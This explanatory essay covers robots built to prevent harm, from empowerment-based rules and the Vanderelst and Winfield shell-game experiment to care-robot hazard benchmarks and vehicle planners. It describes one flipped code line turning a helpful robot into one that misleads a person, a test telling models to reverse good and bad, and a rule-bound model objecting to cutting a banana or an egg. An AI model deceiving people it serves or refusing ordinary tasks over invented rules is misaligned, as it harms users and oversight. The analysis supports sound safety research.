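I(A; S′) is the information that the agent's actions A carry about its later sensor readings S′, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. When actions have predictable results, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

The robot tries to keep a person's empowerment high. Suppose a woman on a grid can step in four directions or stay put. She has five options, so her empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. If the robot stands next to her, it blocks one direction and leaves her with four options, or 2 bits. If she falls into the hole, nothing she does makes any difference, so she has 0 bits. A robot that maximises her expected empowerment should therefore block her when 2 > 2.3(1 − p), where p is the chance of a fall, which means when p is above about 14%. The designer doesn't have to specify how bad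 a fall is or how annoying it is to be blocked.

In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser that is harmless to the robot blocks a person's path. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so that she can get past, and low when the robot is right beside her and in her way. The robot has a reason to block the laser only when she is close enough to use the gap.

Two further quantities stand in for Asimov's other laws. The robot's own empowerment gives it a reason to avoid destruction. "Transfer empowerment", the person's influence on what the robot perceives, gives it a reason to stay within their reach and respond to them reliably. In a computer game that used a weighted combination of such quantities, a companion character first escaped death, then rescued the player, who had more health left than it did, and finally dealt with the remaining enemy.

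The rule handles false alarms well because it has a built-in penalty for getting in someone's way, but it still depends on predicting what the person will do. Salge and Polani explain that an agent may value being able to jump off a cliff without ever wanting to jump. A robot that counted the woman's options without predicting her next step would treat the hole as one more place she could go.

It does less well on the hard cases. It ignores whether the woman who climbs down for her phone knows what she is doing, because it protects her options rather than her wishes. It might also stop a patient from having an anaesthetic, because that would remove all her options for an hour. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the robot considers only a short period, so it can miss the long-term advantages of something that is restrictive now. It also ignores pain unless the pain limits what someone can do.

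If the woman orders the robot out of the way, obeying makes it more responsive to her but may let her fall, so the designer again has to choose weights. The case of two people is the most troubling. If an engineer simply added up their empowerment, a person who could walk in any direction would contribute 2.3 bits and someone who could only go forwards, go back or stay put would contribute 1.6, so the robot would save the more mobile person for that reason alone. Salge and Polani do not claim that empowerment is a complete ethics for robots, and it would need at least a separate rule for treating people equally.

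### How people judge robots that act or stand by

Psychologists have mostly studied these judgments through the trolley problem, in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save several. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people expected a robot to pull the lever, sacrificing one person to save four. They judged a human less severely for not pulling it.

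Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found the same asymmetry in three further studies. People blamed a robot more for letting the four die than for sacrificing the one, but blamed a human more for the sacrifice. This difference may not mean that people want robots to intervene more readily than humans. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, used a dilemma about national security and concluded that people apply the same norms to artificial agents and humans, and differ only in how much they blame each.

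*Why people judge humans differently from machines* also reports on more than 80 randomised experiments that compared reactions to humans and machines. The researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

A rescue on the pavement differs from the trolley problem because the robot bumps the same person it is trying to save. If people blame robots for inaction even when acting means killing somebody, they will probably blame one that lets a pedestrian fall to avoid bruising her. But the outcomes in trolley problems are certain, so they don't test how people react to a false alarm. If people judge machines by outcomes, a robot that blocks someone with a 50% chance of falling will be blamed about half the time, even though it was right to act under the 0.4 threshold.

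Manufacturers have a reason to set a robot's threshold for stepping in according to which mistakes attract complaints. Someone the robot bumps unnecessarily knows it and can complain, while someone it fails to save may never learn that it could have helped. A manufacturer that listened only to complaints would therefore end up with a robot that stood by too often.

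## Can the same machinery be used to harm people, and should it be built?

A robot that can figure out how to help someone can use the same ability to work against them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) changed one line of the ethical layer's code, and the robot then misled the proxy human it had been helping. Winfield now doubts that anyone should put ethical rules into driverless cars and other machines that can kill. Some researchers object to moral machines for different reasons, and others still want to build them.

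### The shell game

In 2014 BBC radio presenter Justin Webb asked Winfield whether being able to make an ethical robot meant he could also make an unethical one. Winfield writes in *The dark side of ethical robots* (Robohub, 2016) that the answer was of course yes, but that he had not realised how easy it would be. His colleague Vanderelst then designed an experiment based on the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and the player bets on which one.

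Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a robotic assistant called Walter that helps a player find a ball hidden under a cup. Walter can see the ball with X-ray vision, so it points to the correct cup and stops the player from choosing a wrong one. To do that, it has to predict how the player will respond when it points, and it needs a model of what the player wants.

The laboratory version used two NAO robots and two marked spots on the floor, which served as buttons. A robot pressed a button by walking onto it. The experimenters told only the A-robot which button was correct, so the H-robot had to guess. The correct button stood for a reward and the wrong one for a penalty.

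About once a second, the A-robot's ethical layer compared five actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right button. It assumed that the H-robot was heading for whichever button was closer to its direction of travel. It also assumed that the H-robot would go to any button the A-robot pointed at.

The layer scored each robot by how far it would end up from the wrong button, using the same S-shaped curve as in the rescue experiments, from 0.08 on the button to almost 1 a metre away. One line of code then turned the two scores into the desirability of the action, q. The researchers ran three versions of that line:

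| Version | q | H-robot heads for the correct button | H-robot heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | H-robot's score | A-robot does nothing, and the H-robot wins | A-robot points to the correct button, and the H-robot switches and wins |
| Competitive | A-robot's score | A-robot walks to the correct button and blocks the H-robot | A-robot walks to the correct button, and the H-robot loses |
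| Aggressive | −(H-robot's score) | A-robot points to the wrong button, and the H-robot switches and loses | A-robot does nothing, and the H-robot loses |

Suppose the H-robot is heading for the wrong button. If the A-robot does nothing, the H-robot will score 0.08. If the A-robot points to the correct button, the H-robot will score almost 1, so the helpful version points. The minus sign turns these values into −0.08 and almost −1, which makes doing nothing the better choice for the aggressive version.

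The competitive version depends on a quirk of the scoring. The score measures only how far the A-robot ends up from the wrong button, not whether it reaches the correct one. If the robot starts a metre from the wrong button, it scores more than 0.999 by standing still, and walking to the correct button adds less than 0.001. This small gain was enough to make it walk because the layer applied its 0.2 margin to the difference between the best and worst actions. If the layer had compared the best action with the next best, the robot would have stayed where it was.

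### How much the experiment proves

Vanderelst and Winfield plot only three replications of each case, or 18 runs in all. The small number matters less here than in the rescue experiments, because they claim only that the change is possible, not that it works every time. They call the result "hardly surprising", since anyone can predict it from the three versions of the line.

The experiment is less informative about people. The aggressive robot succeeded because the H-robot's program made it go wherever the A-robot pointed. A person might well do the same at first. *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, a summary from the Spanish AI research institute IIIA-CSIC, points out that people often treat moving, goal-oriented machines as "quasi-social actors", which can lead to deception. But a player who lost twice would probably stop following the robot's directions. There were only two buttons,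 so a player who realised that the robot always pointed to the wrong one could win every time by choosing the other.

A robot that gave good advice for months and bad advice only when a lot of money was at stake would be much harder to catch. Building it would take more than adding a minus sign, because the robot would also have to predict when its owner might become suspicious.

The aggressive robot could also do nothing worse than point or get in the way, because its layer had no other actions to choose from. A designer can use this limit deliberately by making a robot light, slow and able only to call out or stand in someone's path. Reversing that robot's rule could still cause a bad fall, but it could not make the robot as dangerous as a car driven at a crowd.

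### Do ethical robots raise the total risk?

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an earlier preprint of the same work, claimed that developing ethical robots without governance backed by law would increase "the risks of robotic malpractice". The experiment shows that a robot can use predictions about people for any goal. The claim that risk would increase is much stronger, because it compares a world with ethical robots to one without them, where robots would still predict people.

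Any robot that moves quickly among people needs some way to anticipate them, and a saboteur could exploit that ability even if nobody ever built an ethical robot. For example, the robot in the Bristol group's corridor experiment had no ethical rule, but if someone had turned its penalty for danger into a reward, it would have steered towards the other robots.

Vanderelst and Winfield give two arguments that ethical robots are still worse. One is that such robots will eventually need to understand people's weaknesses, preferences, desires and emotions, and the better a robot understands these, the more ways it can be abused. This applies to Walter, which has to know that its owner dislikes losing money, but much less to a minimally ethical robot near a hole, which only needs to know where someone is going and that falling is bad for her.

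The other argument is that a hacker could turn an ethical robot into a weapon far more easily than one without explicit ethics. Vanderelst and Winfield say an ethical robot is "uniquely vulnerable" because its behaviour depends on a small number of rules. Their experiment did not test this, because all three versions of the robot had an ethical layer. A proper test would give hackers one robot with the layer and one without it, and measure how long they took to make each one dangerous. The difference might be small, since the corridor robot's penalty was as easy a target as any ethical rule.

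The ethical layer gives an attacker one advantage, because it can start new actions and override the controller. A component that only vetoes actions gives an attacker less control, since the robot can do only what its controller proposes.

Whether the added risk is worth taking depends on how much good the rule does. Suppose the rule prevents b serious injuries per robot per year but raises the yearly chance of a successful attack by p. If a hijacked robot causes h serious injuries before somebody stops it, the rule does more good than harm when

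b > p × h.

Suppose a robot prevents one serious injury every 50 years, so b = 0.02. If it would injure one person after a hijacking (h = 1), the rule is worth having as long as it raises the annual chance of an attack by less than two percentage points. For a vehicle that could injure ten people (h = 10), the limit is 0.2 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real ethical robot. But the formula explains why Vanderelst and Winfield direct their strongest warning at "safety critical robots", where h is large.

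### Encryption, authentication and the law

Vanderelst and Winfield consider who might corrupt a robot's rules. The first candidate is the manufacturer, which could add subtle unethical behaviour to exploit naive or vulnerable customers. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. No technical measure can stop a manufacturer from doing this, because it writes the software. But they think the fear of exposure and standards such as BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, would discourage it.

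The second danger is that, if a robot's settings are adjustable, a user or support engineer could choose harmful ones, by mistake or on purpose. Vanderelst and Winfield therefore recommend fixing the rules in the code, where neither can change them. But fixed rules would prevent a robot from respecting the wishes of a patient who cares more about privacy than safety, a drawback that Vanderelst and Winfield do not discuss. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, argues instead in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) that such robots should adapt their care to each patient's values, within limits set in advance.

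Vanderelst and Winfield worry most about hacking. Their worst case is someone changing the ethics settings of an entire fleet of driverless cars. They suggest encrypting the rules, or requiring each robot to check its rules against a secure server. In the 2016 preprint, a failed check would disable the whole robot, but by 2018 the robot would keep running with only its ethical rules disabled.

The later version is safer for most machines. An attacker could stop every robot in a fleet running the earlier version by making the check fail, perhaps while some were in the middle of a road. The same attack on the later version would end the rescues but leave ordinary obstacle avoidance in place. Someone who relied on the robot to rescue her would lose that protection, but the attack would not make the robot act against her.

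Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that either measure would deter the most determined hackers, who might steal the keys. They conclude that guaranteeing the security of ethical robots is "beyond the scope of engineering" and needs regulation and legislation. But measures that fall short of a guarantee can still be worth taking, just as door locks are worth fitting even though they do not stop every burglar.

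Legislation would not guarantee security either, since hackers already break the law and are hard to find. It would be more useful against manufacturers because they are easy to find, and encryption offers no protection against them. A law could require manufacturers to open their code to inspectors, keep records of their robots' decisions, and pay for harm caused by poor security. Vanderelst and Winfield noted in 2018 that proposals for responsible robotics had not yet led to binding codes, although some laws, such as product liability, already applied to robots.

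Any such law has to specify who is responsible. In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, Susan and Michael Anderson say they ultimately want to blame a machine's unethical behaviour on "its human designers and builders". They think it is good that machines lack the qualities that would make them responsible themselves. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that condemning AI can be a way of excusing ourselves, because its badness is "our badness". Calling the robot in the shell game "aggressive" carries that risk, since the robot had no aims of its own and a person typed the minus sign. If a hacker had typed it, the hacker would deserve most of the blame, but the manufacturer would deserve some if it had left the rules unprotected.

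### Is there a duty to build moral machines?

Winfield reports that Wallach and Allen asked whether we have a moral imperative to try to build ethical robots, and gave a qualified yes. In the 2016 World Economic Forum video, Winfield similarly asked whether we are "morally compelled" to build minimally ethical robots if we can. The argument for a duty is that if a robot is already standing near the hole and a few more lines of code would let it save someone, leaving out that code seems wrong.

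In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins reply that nobody has yet given a good reason to build such machines. They reject the claim that moral machines are inevitable. Robots will work in places where lives are at stake, but that does not mean anyone has to give them a moral role. Corti, for example, is an AI system that listens to emergency calls, estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack, and passes its estimate to the operator, who makes the decision.

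Several of the machine ethicists replying in Poulsen and colleagues object to this. The Andersons say it is the need for machine ethics that is inevitable, because companies are already building autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically. Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, adds that in many settings, such as the hole in the pavement, a human cannot react fast enough. But people decide whether to let a robot intervene at all long before then, and they have plenty of time to think about it.

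Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make a better objection to the idea that machines need ethics to prevent harm. Engineers already prevent harm with safety features, such as guards on lawn mowers and sensors in lift doors, and by keeping dangerous machines out of unsuitable places. These examples do not cover harm through inaction, but the same reasoning applies to the hole. A barrier around it would protect everyone, even when no robot was nearby, and nobody could hack it. A robot would be more useful where nobody has noticed the hazard or had time to fence it off, but the Bristol robots could not detect such hazards.

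Giving a machine the power to overrule people also creates new ways to harm them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner by car. The car detects the alcohol on her breath and will not start. A consequence engine could make the same mistake if a woman ran towards a hole to escape an attacker missing from its simulation. It would block her, and its record of the decision would show no error.

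They also worry about "moral deskilling", meaning that people who leave moral decisions to machines may get worse at making them. If robots reliably caught pedestrians at the edge of holes, bystanders might stop stepping in. This is plausible, but rescue robots would have to be very common before anyone relied on them like that.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. They argue that if a robot is really meant to be safe, its makers should call it a safe robot. This would make advertising more honest, but it would do little about the dangers in the shell game. A company could sell the Bristol robot as a "fall-prevention robot" with the same software, and a hacker could reverse its rule just as easily.

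*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) accepts that there are good initial reasons to pursue the field, but sets out several risks. Moral machines might fail or fall into the wrong hands, as in the shell game. They might also spread one set of values at the expense of others, weaken people's own sense of responsibility, or become beings with moral claims of their own. The last risk hardly applies to an e-puck, but even a very simple robot could spread one set of values, because whoever sets the score for a bump or for ignoring an objection sets it for everyone the robot meets.

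### Studying ethical robots without selling them

Winfield has changed his view more than once. In February 2018, he wrote in Robohub that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but that he was now "not so sure". Even strong governance no longer seemed to him enough to justify ethical decision-making in driverless cars. In 2025, he gave a talk titled "How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't".

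He never concluded that the research should stop. In his contribution to the 2019 replies, he treats it as a scientific inquiry into whether a computer can model moral behaviour at all and what "cognitive machinery" that would take. He remains sceptical about using such robots in the real world. His co-authors disagree about where moral machines belong, but they all think studying these machines has considerable value.

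Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that building ethical robots teaches us much about human morality, which depends on emotion, evolution and circumstances that a programmed theory leaves out. The Bristol experiments partly support both sides. They show that prediction and a short rule are enough to produce a rescue, which was not obvious beforehand, but not that people rescue each other this way.

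This kind of research could also help someone who wants to build a harmful robot. The 2018 paper prints all three versions of the line that the experimenters changed. Publishing them probably adds very little danger, because anyone who could build the rest of the ethical layer could also work out where to add a minus sign to make it harmful.

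## Could care and household robots use it?

A care robot could use a consequence engine at home, but only if it could recognise hazards that nobody had listed for it. Language and vision models can now supply much of that knowledge when someone describes the scene in words. They do worse with video, and in tests they have rarely warned of danger at the right moment.

A robot that could prevent harm at home would have plenty to do. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) cites the National Safety Council's count of nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. Typically, more than half of such deaths happen at home, and falls are among the leading causes.

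### An older woman and a wet floor

Suppose an 82-year-old woman gets up from her armchair to make tea. The dishwasher has leaked, leaving a puddle on the kitchen tiles 4 m away, between her and the kettle. She walks at 0.8 m per second, so she will reach the puddle in 5 seconds. Her care robot is in the kitchen.

If the puddle were the hole in the Bristol arena, the robot would need almost no new abilities. In a real kitchen, every step is harder:

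| What the robot must do | In the Bristol laboratory | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Find the hazard | The experimenters entered the hole's position | The robot has to notice clear water on shiny tiles and know that it is slippery |
| Find the person | External cameras tracked markers on the H-robot | The robot has to see her with its own camera, past a table and a half-open door |
| Predict her path | The H-robot drove straight ahead at a steady speed | She may stop, go back for her glasses or reach for the worktop |
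| Predict the harm | Entering the hole always counted as a fall | Most people who step on a wet floor stay upright |
| Prevent it | The H-robot turned away from obstacles | She may step around the robot, lean on it or lose her balance |

Uncertainty about harm changes what the robot should do. To use invented numbers, if she has a 0.9 probability of stepping in the puddle and one step in ten on wet tiles ends in a fall, her chance of falling is 0.09. A fall scores 10 on the Bristol scale, so the expected harm is 0.9 points. A low-speed collision scores 4, so the robot should not bump into her.

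Even 4 points is too low for this woman, because a minor bump can break a frail person's hip. If the robot had a one-in-four chance of knocking her over, it would be more dangerous to her than the puddle.

The robot therefore needs gentler actions. It could call out, or park beside the puddle early enough for her to see it and walk around, as Zapata and colleagues' robot did with a backpack. But moving also has risks. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, points out that a single action may immediately change how dangerous the surroundings are. A robot that hurried across the tiles could startle her, spread the water with its wheels, or block her from the worktop she was about to hold. The engine could account for these risks only if its simulator included water and a person's balance, and the two-dimensional simulator in the e-puck experiments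 included neither.

### May the robot deceive her?

A robot that can talk could also keep her out of the kitchen by telling her that the kettle is broken. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022), Chen, Surendran and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Penn State asked people when deception by a carer or playmate is acceptable. In January 2020 they surveyed 100 members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The next month they surveyed 22 of the 30 ethics experts they had invited.

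In one scenario, an older adult with memory problems is learning to sort pills, and a mistake could be fatal. The researchers asked whether it was acceptable to deceive the adult to keep them engaged. In the other, a child plays the board game Connect Four, and an adult or a robot could lose on purpose or let the child cheat.

The public answered yes or no. The experts answered according to each of five ethical theories and could also say "uncertain", which they did in 22% of answers about the pills and 38% of answers about the game. Chen and colleagues left out the uncertain answers, then tested whether people judged deception differently in the two scenarios. They compared cases where the adult and the child were both frustrated, first when each had made one mistake and then when both were doing badly.

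| Basis of the judgment | One mistake each | Half the pills wrong, five games lost in a row |
|---|---|---|
| The public's own view | p = 0.055 | p < 0.001 |
| Utilitarianism | p = 0.219 | p = 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | p = 0.063 | p = 0.032 |
| Social justice theory | p = 0.250 | p = 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | p = 0.031 | p = 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | p = 0.125 | p = 0.008 |

A low p means that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. When the older adult and the child were both doing badly, the public was more opposed to deceiving the older adult, and so were the experts under every theory except social justice. When each had made one mistake, only the ethics of care gave a clear difference, again with more opposition to deceiving the older adult.

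The contrast between theories in the milder case may be due to one expert's answers. The test counts only experts who answered the two scenarios differently. If there were five and their answers all differed in the same direction, p would be 2 × 0.5^5 = 0.0625, the value for Kantian ethics. With six, it would be 0.03125, the value for the ethics of care.

The public and the experts therefore look fairly similar. The clearest difference is in the milder case, where the public narrowly missed the threshold and the ethics of care passed it. But the published tests compare the two scenarios, not the two groups. The experts were also applying theories, so their answers do not show whether they personally disagreed with the public.

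The survey suggests that people would be wary of a care robot that misled an older adult about something dangerous. It does not settle whether the robot may lie to prevent a fall, because the deception in the pill scenario was meant to keep the adult motivated. In the kitchen, the robot can usually avoid lying by saying that the floor is wet.

### Rules written from photographs and injury reports

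A robot cannot warn her about the floor unless it knows that wet tiles are slippery, and engineers cannot write down every fact of this kind. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had language and vision models write the rules instead. A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that a model reads before it judges an action. The group, at Google DeepMind, produced its constitutions in four steps:

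1. They took ordinary images of homes and offices from cameras on robots and people.
2. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make each scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change.
3. The model invented a situation for the new image, wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in it, and wrote rules that would prevent the bad ones.
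4. A program combined the rules into a constitution. In the most successful method, it added a rule only if the constitution did not already cover it and the rule caused no ethical conflict.

Sermanet and colleagues then improved some constitutions by having a model look for a case where a rule gave the wrong result and amend the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring people would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so an amended version lets it minimise harm.

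They tested the constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how often a model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. Some of the questions come from reports of injuries treated in about 100 American hospitals. In one, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and the pupils are about to change classes. The model has to classify leaving without putting up warning signs as undesirable. The robot in the kitchen needs to make a very similar judgement.

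The researchers ran each test twice. The second time, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution.

| Constitution | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to reverse good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws after ten amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 63.4% |
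| 128 generated rules after ten amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's best result, 84.3%, is the average of the two figures in the last row. In normal use, the model scored only about four percentage points higher with the amended rules than without a constitution. The gain was much larger in the reversed test, but Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. Still, the long constitution seems to offer some protection against an attack like the minus sign in the shell game, provided that the attacker cannot also edit the rules.

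That protection takes a lot of processing, because the model has to read the amended rules before judging an action, and they run to almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. Amendments also do not always help. They made Asimov's laws match people's judgments less often.

The failures in a live demonstration were more revealing than the scores. The model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution included a rule to protect fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because of a rule protecting living things. Sermanet and colleagues regard this as a moral judgment on which people disagree. A shorter constitution of 64 rules includes the instruction to "obtain consent before performing any actions". A robot following this literally would have to ask the woman's permission before driving over to the puddle, with only five seconds to spare. The researchers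 say their constitutions are for research only, not for uses that need safety guarantees.

These tests also leave out most of what makes harm through inaction hard to prevent. The system being tested is given an instruction or a choice and has to judge whether it is undesirable. Nobody gives the robot in the kitchen an instruction about the puddle, so it has to notice the danger while doing something else.

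### Recognising a danger and acting in time

Jindal and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested some of the missing abilities in a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. It begins with 319 written scenarios based on hospital reports. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of them. The models were worse at predicting how a proposed action would change the risk, with a top score of 74%. A consequence engine needs this ability to compare the results of several actions.

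The models did worse with video than with text. The researchers used an AI video generator to make 287 clips, each 5 to 10 seconds long, and asked the models to recognise risks in them. Accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5, 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1, and down by a smaller amount for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The models also had to identify the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and within half a second in 56% of the clips. The woman covers 60 cm in 0.75 seconds, so with an error of that size she could reach the puddle before the robot acted. The test was also easier than real life, because the clips showed the situation becoming dangerous before the model had to answer.

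*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured timing more strictly. Its 438 videos show household robots about to cause an accident. For each video, annotators marked when the danger first became visible and when it became too late to prevent the accident. A warning counted as well timed if it came after the first point and at least 0.2 seconds before the second.

Pu and colleagues tested 16 existing models and their own system, HD-Guard. In HD-Guard, a small model monitors the scene continuously and stops the robot when the danger is obvious. When the small model's result is uncertain, a larger model analyzes the scene.

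| System | Raised an alarm | Raised it too early | Raised it at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1% | 37.9% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6% | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.0% | 53.9% | 22.2% |
| HD-Guard | 86.5% | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The high alarm scores mean little by themselves, because every video contains a danger and a program that sounded the alarm at the start of each one would score 100%. InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, had the best timing, but it timed the alarm correctly in fewer than one video in four. Models often overlooked an important object or failed to work out what would happen next. Newer models may do better, but they would have to improve a great deal. Jindal and colleagues hope that AI systems will eventually meet standards such as IEC 61508, whose lowest level requires an emergency function to work at least nine times out of ten.

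The robots in these videos cause the danger themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about cases like a person walking towards a puddle. *HomeGuard* (2026) describes a system that looks for risks in the setting of a household task. Its test set, which shares the name HomeSafe-Bench with another test set, contains 512 images of unsafe scenes and 272 of safe ones. Researchers can use the safe scenes to count false alarms.

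At home, even a low rate of false alarms adds up. A robot that checked the floor once a minute for 16 hours would make 960 checks a day. If it wrongly reported a hazard in 1% of them, the woman would hear nearly ten false warnings and would probably ignore a real one.

Puddles are also unusually hard to see. *TSHA* (2026), which presents a test of home hazards based mainly on real-world data, reports that turning a scene into text loses information and makes ambiguous or barely visible hazards harder to identify. Clear water on pale tiles is both ambiguous and barely visible. The paper also notes that an earlier collection, SafetyDetect, has 1,000 samples but covers only three categories of hazard. A model could therefore do well on that collection without ever being shown a wet floor.

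### Finding the puddle before she gets up

The answer would have to be fast as well as accurate. HD-Guard had an average delay of 3.1 seconds, in which the woman would walk about 2.5 m. If the robot then needed 0.75 seconds to find a suitable action, as Zapata and colleagues' robot did, it would have just over a second left to act. A larger model that Pu and colleagues tested took 6.25 seconds, so she would have reached the puddle more than a second before it finished.

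But the puddle was there before she stood up, so a robot could use a slow model to inspect the kitchen while she was still in her armchair and mark the wet area in the consequence engine's world model. The engine could then treat the puddle much as it treated the hole in Bristol, making a new forecast every half second.

This arrangement gives each component a job that suits it. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly separates identifying a hazard, deciding on a response, and carrying it out within physical limits. Here, the vision model would identify the hazard and the consequence engine would decide on the response.

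If the robot notices the hazard early, it also has better options than blocking her way. It could mop the floor, warn her before she gets up, or ask someone for help. Most are ordinary household tasks, and none requires a forecast accurate to half a second.

For this to work, the robot needs a memory that HD-Guard lacks. To save time, the larger model in HD-Guard looks only at the last two frames of video. In one case it missed a hazard because the decisive clue had appeared before those frames. A robot with this limitation would forget the puddle as soon as it left the kitchen. A robot that did remember the puddle would also need to find out when someone had mopped the floor, or it would keep steering her around the spot after it was dry.

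Inspecting for hazards in advance doesn't help with sudden dangers, such as a glass slipping from a person's hand or a dog running between their feet. The robot then has to recognise the hazard, predict the harm and respond within a second or two, and the timing results suggest that current systems would usually fail.

### Robots that stop when someone comes near

Google DeepMind released new robot models in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says the models can detect people nearby and safely stop the robot if someone comes too close. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the planning model stopped a humanoid when a person was near and let it continue once the area was clear.

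The company also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that direct a robot's actions. It tests whether the model refuses unsafe actions, can tell if a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. All three are useful in a care robot, but they mostly concern harm the robot itself might cause.

Neither announcement describes a robot that moves to protect someone from a hazard it did not create. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* comes closer with an example in which a model watches a video of a child near an electrical outlet and identifies the danger, but no robot goes to the child. Hansen and Xu also report that the new planning model could find important moments in a video with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Their example is the moment to stop pouring coffee, so we can't infer much from the result about preventing injuries.

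Stopping near people can even interfere with a rescue. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct humanoid robots, includes a rule that a robot must halt when a person is within 0.5 m. According to the paper, a simple monitor can enforce such a rule without a language model. The benchmark bases its rules on a standard for industrial robots. In a factory, the robot is often the main danger, so stopping it usually makes people safer.

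The main danger in the kitchen is the puddle. If the woman came within 0.5 m of the robot while it was still on its way, a safety rule would make it stop before it reached the place where it could help. In the original Bristol example, standing still was one of the three actions that let the human fall into the hole. A robot that parked beside the puddle before she arrived would satisfy the rule and still protect her. To rescue anyone at closer range, it would need an exception to the rule, and its makers would have to show that the exception was safe.

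The main safety standard for such robots, ISO 13482, gives makers little reason to add a rescue function. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots that do household tasks, help people move or carry them. It deals with hazards associated with using the robot, so a robot can comply without doing anything about a puddle from a leaking dishwasher. If the maker does add a rescue function, it has to assess every new way the robot could startle, trip or hit someone.

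Developers who want to use Google DeepMind's planning model for this purpose also face a contractual obstacle. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and anything else in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Preventing an 82-year-old from falling is clearly safety-critical work.

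Winfield stated in 2025 that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use. Google DeepMind's releases are consistent with this, but they come from a single developer, so they don't rule out that another company sells a robot that physically intervenes.

A high score on a benchmark would not be enough to put such a robot in a care home. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after they go into use, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic tests how a model behaves but does not certify the whole robot. The model might detect every puddle and still direct a machine with weak brakes. The benchmark also does not establish what a particular robot may do in a particular building, so someone at the care home would have to decide, for example, whether the robot may touch a resident to stop her from falling, or only call out and fetch a nurse.

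## Could autonomous vehicles use it?

Driverless cars already do most of what a consequence engine does. They predict where other road users are going, score several possible paths and follow the best one. But engineers design this software to keep the car from hitting anyone, while a minimally ethical robot also acts when something else is about to hurt someone.

### How a car chooses its path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that works in four steps:

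1. It generates many trajectories (short paths with a speed at each point) and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, according to whether they are too risky, for example.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best level that has any.
4. The car follows the cheapest trajectory for one time step, and the planner starts again.

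| | Bristol consequence engine | Geisslinger and colleagues' planner |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Moves to 30 points on the floor | Sampled trajectories |
| Forecast for others | A straight line, unless an obstacle is in the way | A most likely path from a neural network, with probabilities around it |
| Score | Danger to the robot and the humans, plus progress to the goal | Risk, comfort and progress |
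| Harm that counts | A fall into the hole, even if the robot had no part in it | Collisions that involve the car |

The last row matters most. Suppose a driverless car has stopped to let a woman cross, and a second car is about to overtake it and hit her. The stopped car won't hit her, so its planner calculates that she is at almost no risk.

Engineers could add collisions between other road users to the score, but that would not be enough. In Geisslinger and colleagues' simulations, other road users did not react to the driverless car. The second car would therefore hit the woman whatever the first car did, so every trajectory would receive the same penalty and the choice would not change. The Bristol robot could rescue the H-robot because, in its simulator, the H-robot turned away from obstacles. A car would need a similar model of how drivers and pedestrians respond to a horn or a blocked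 lane.

### What an early prediction is worth

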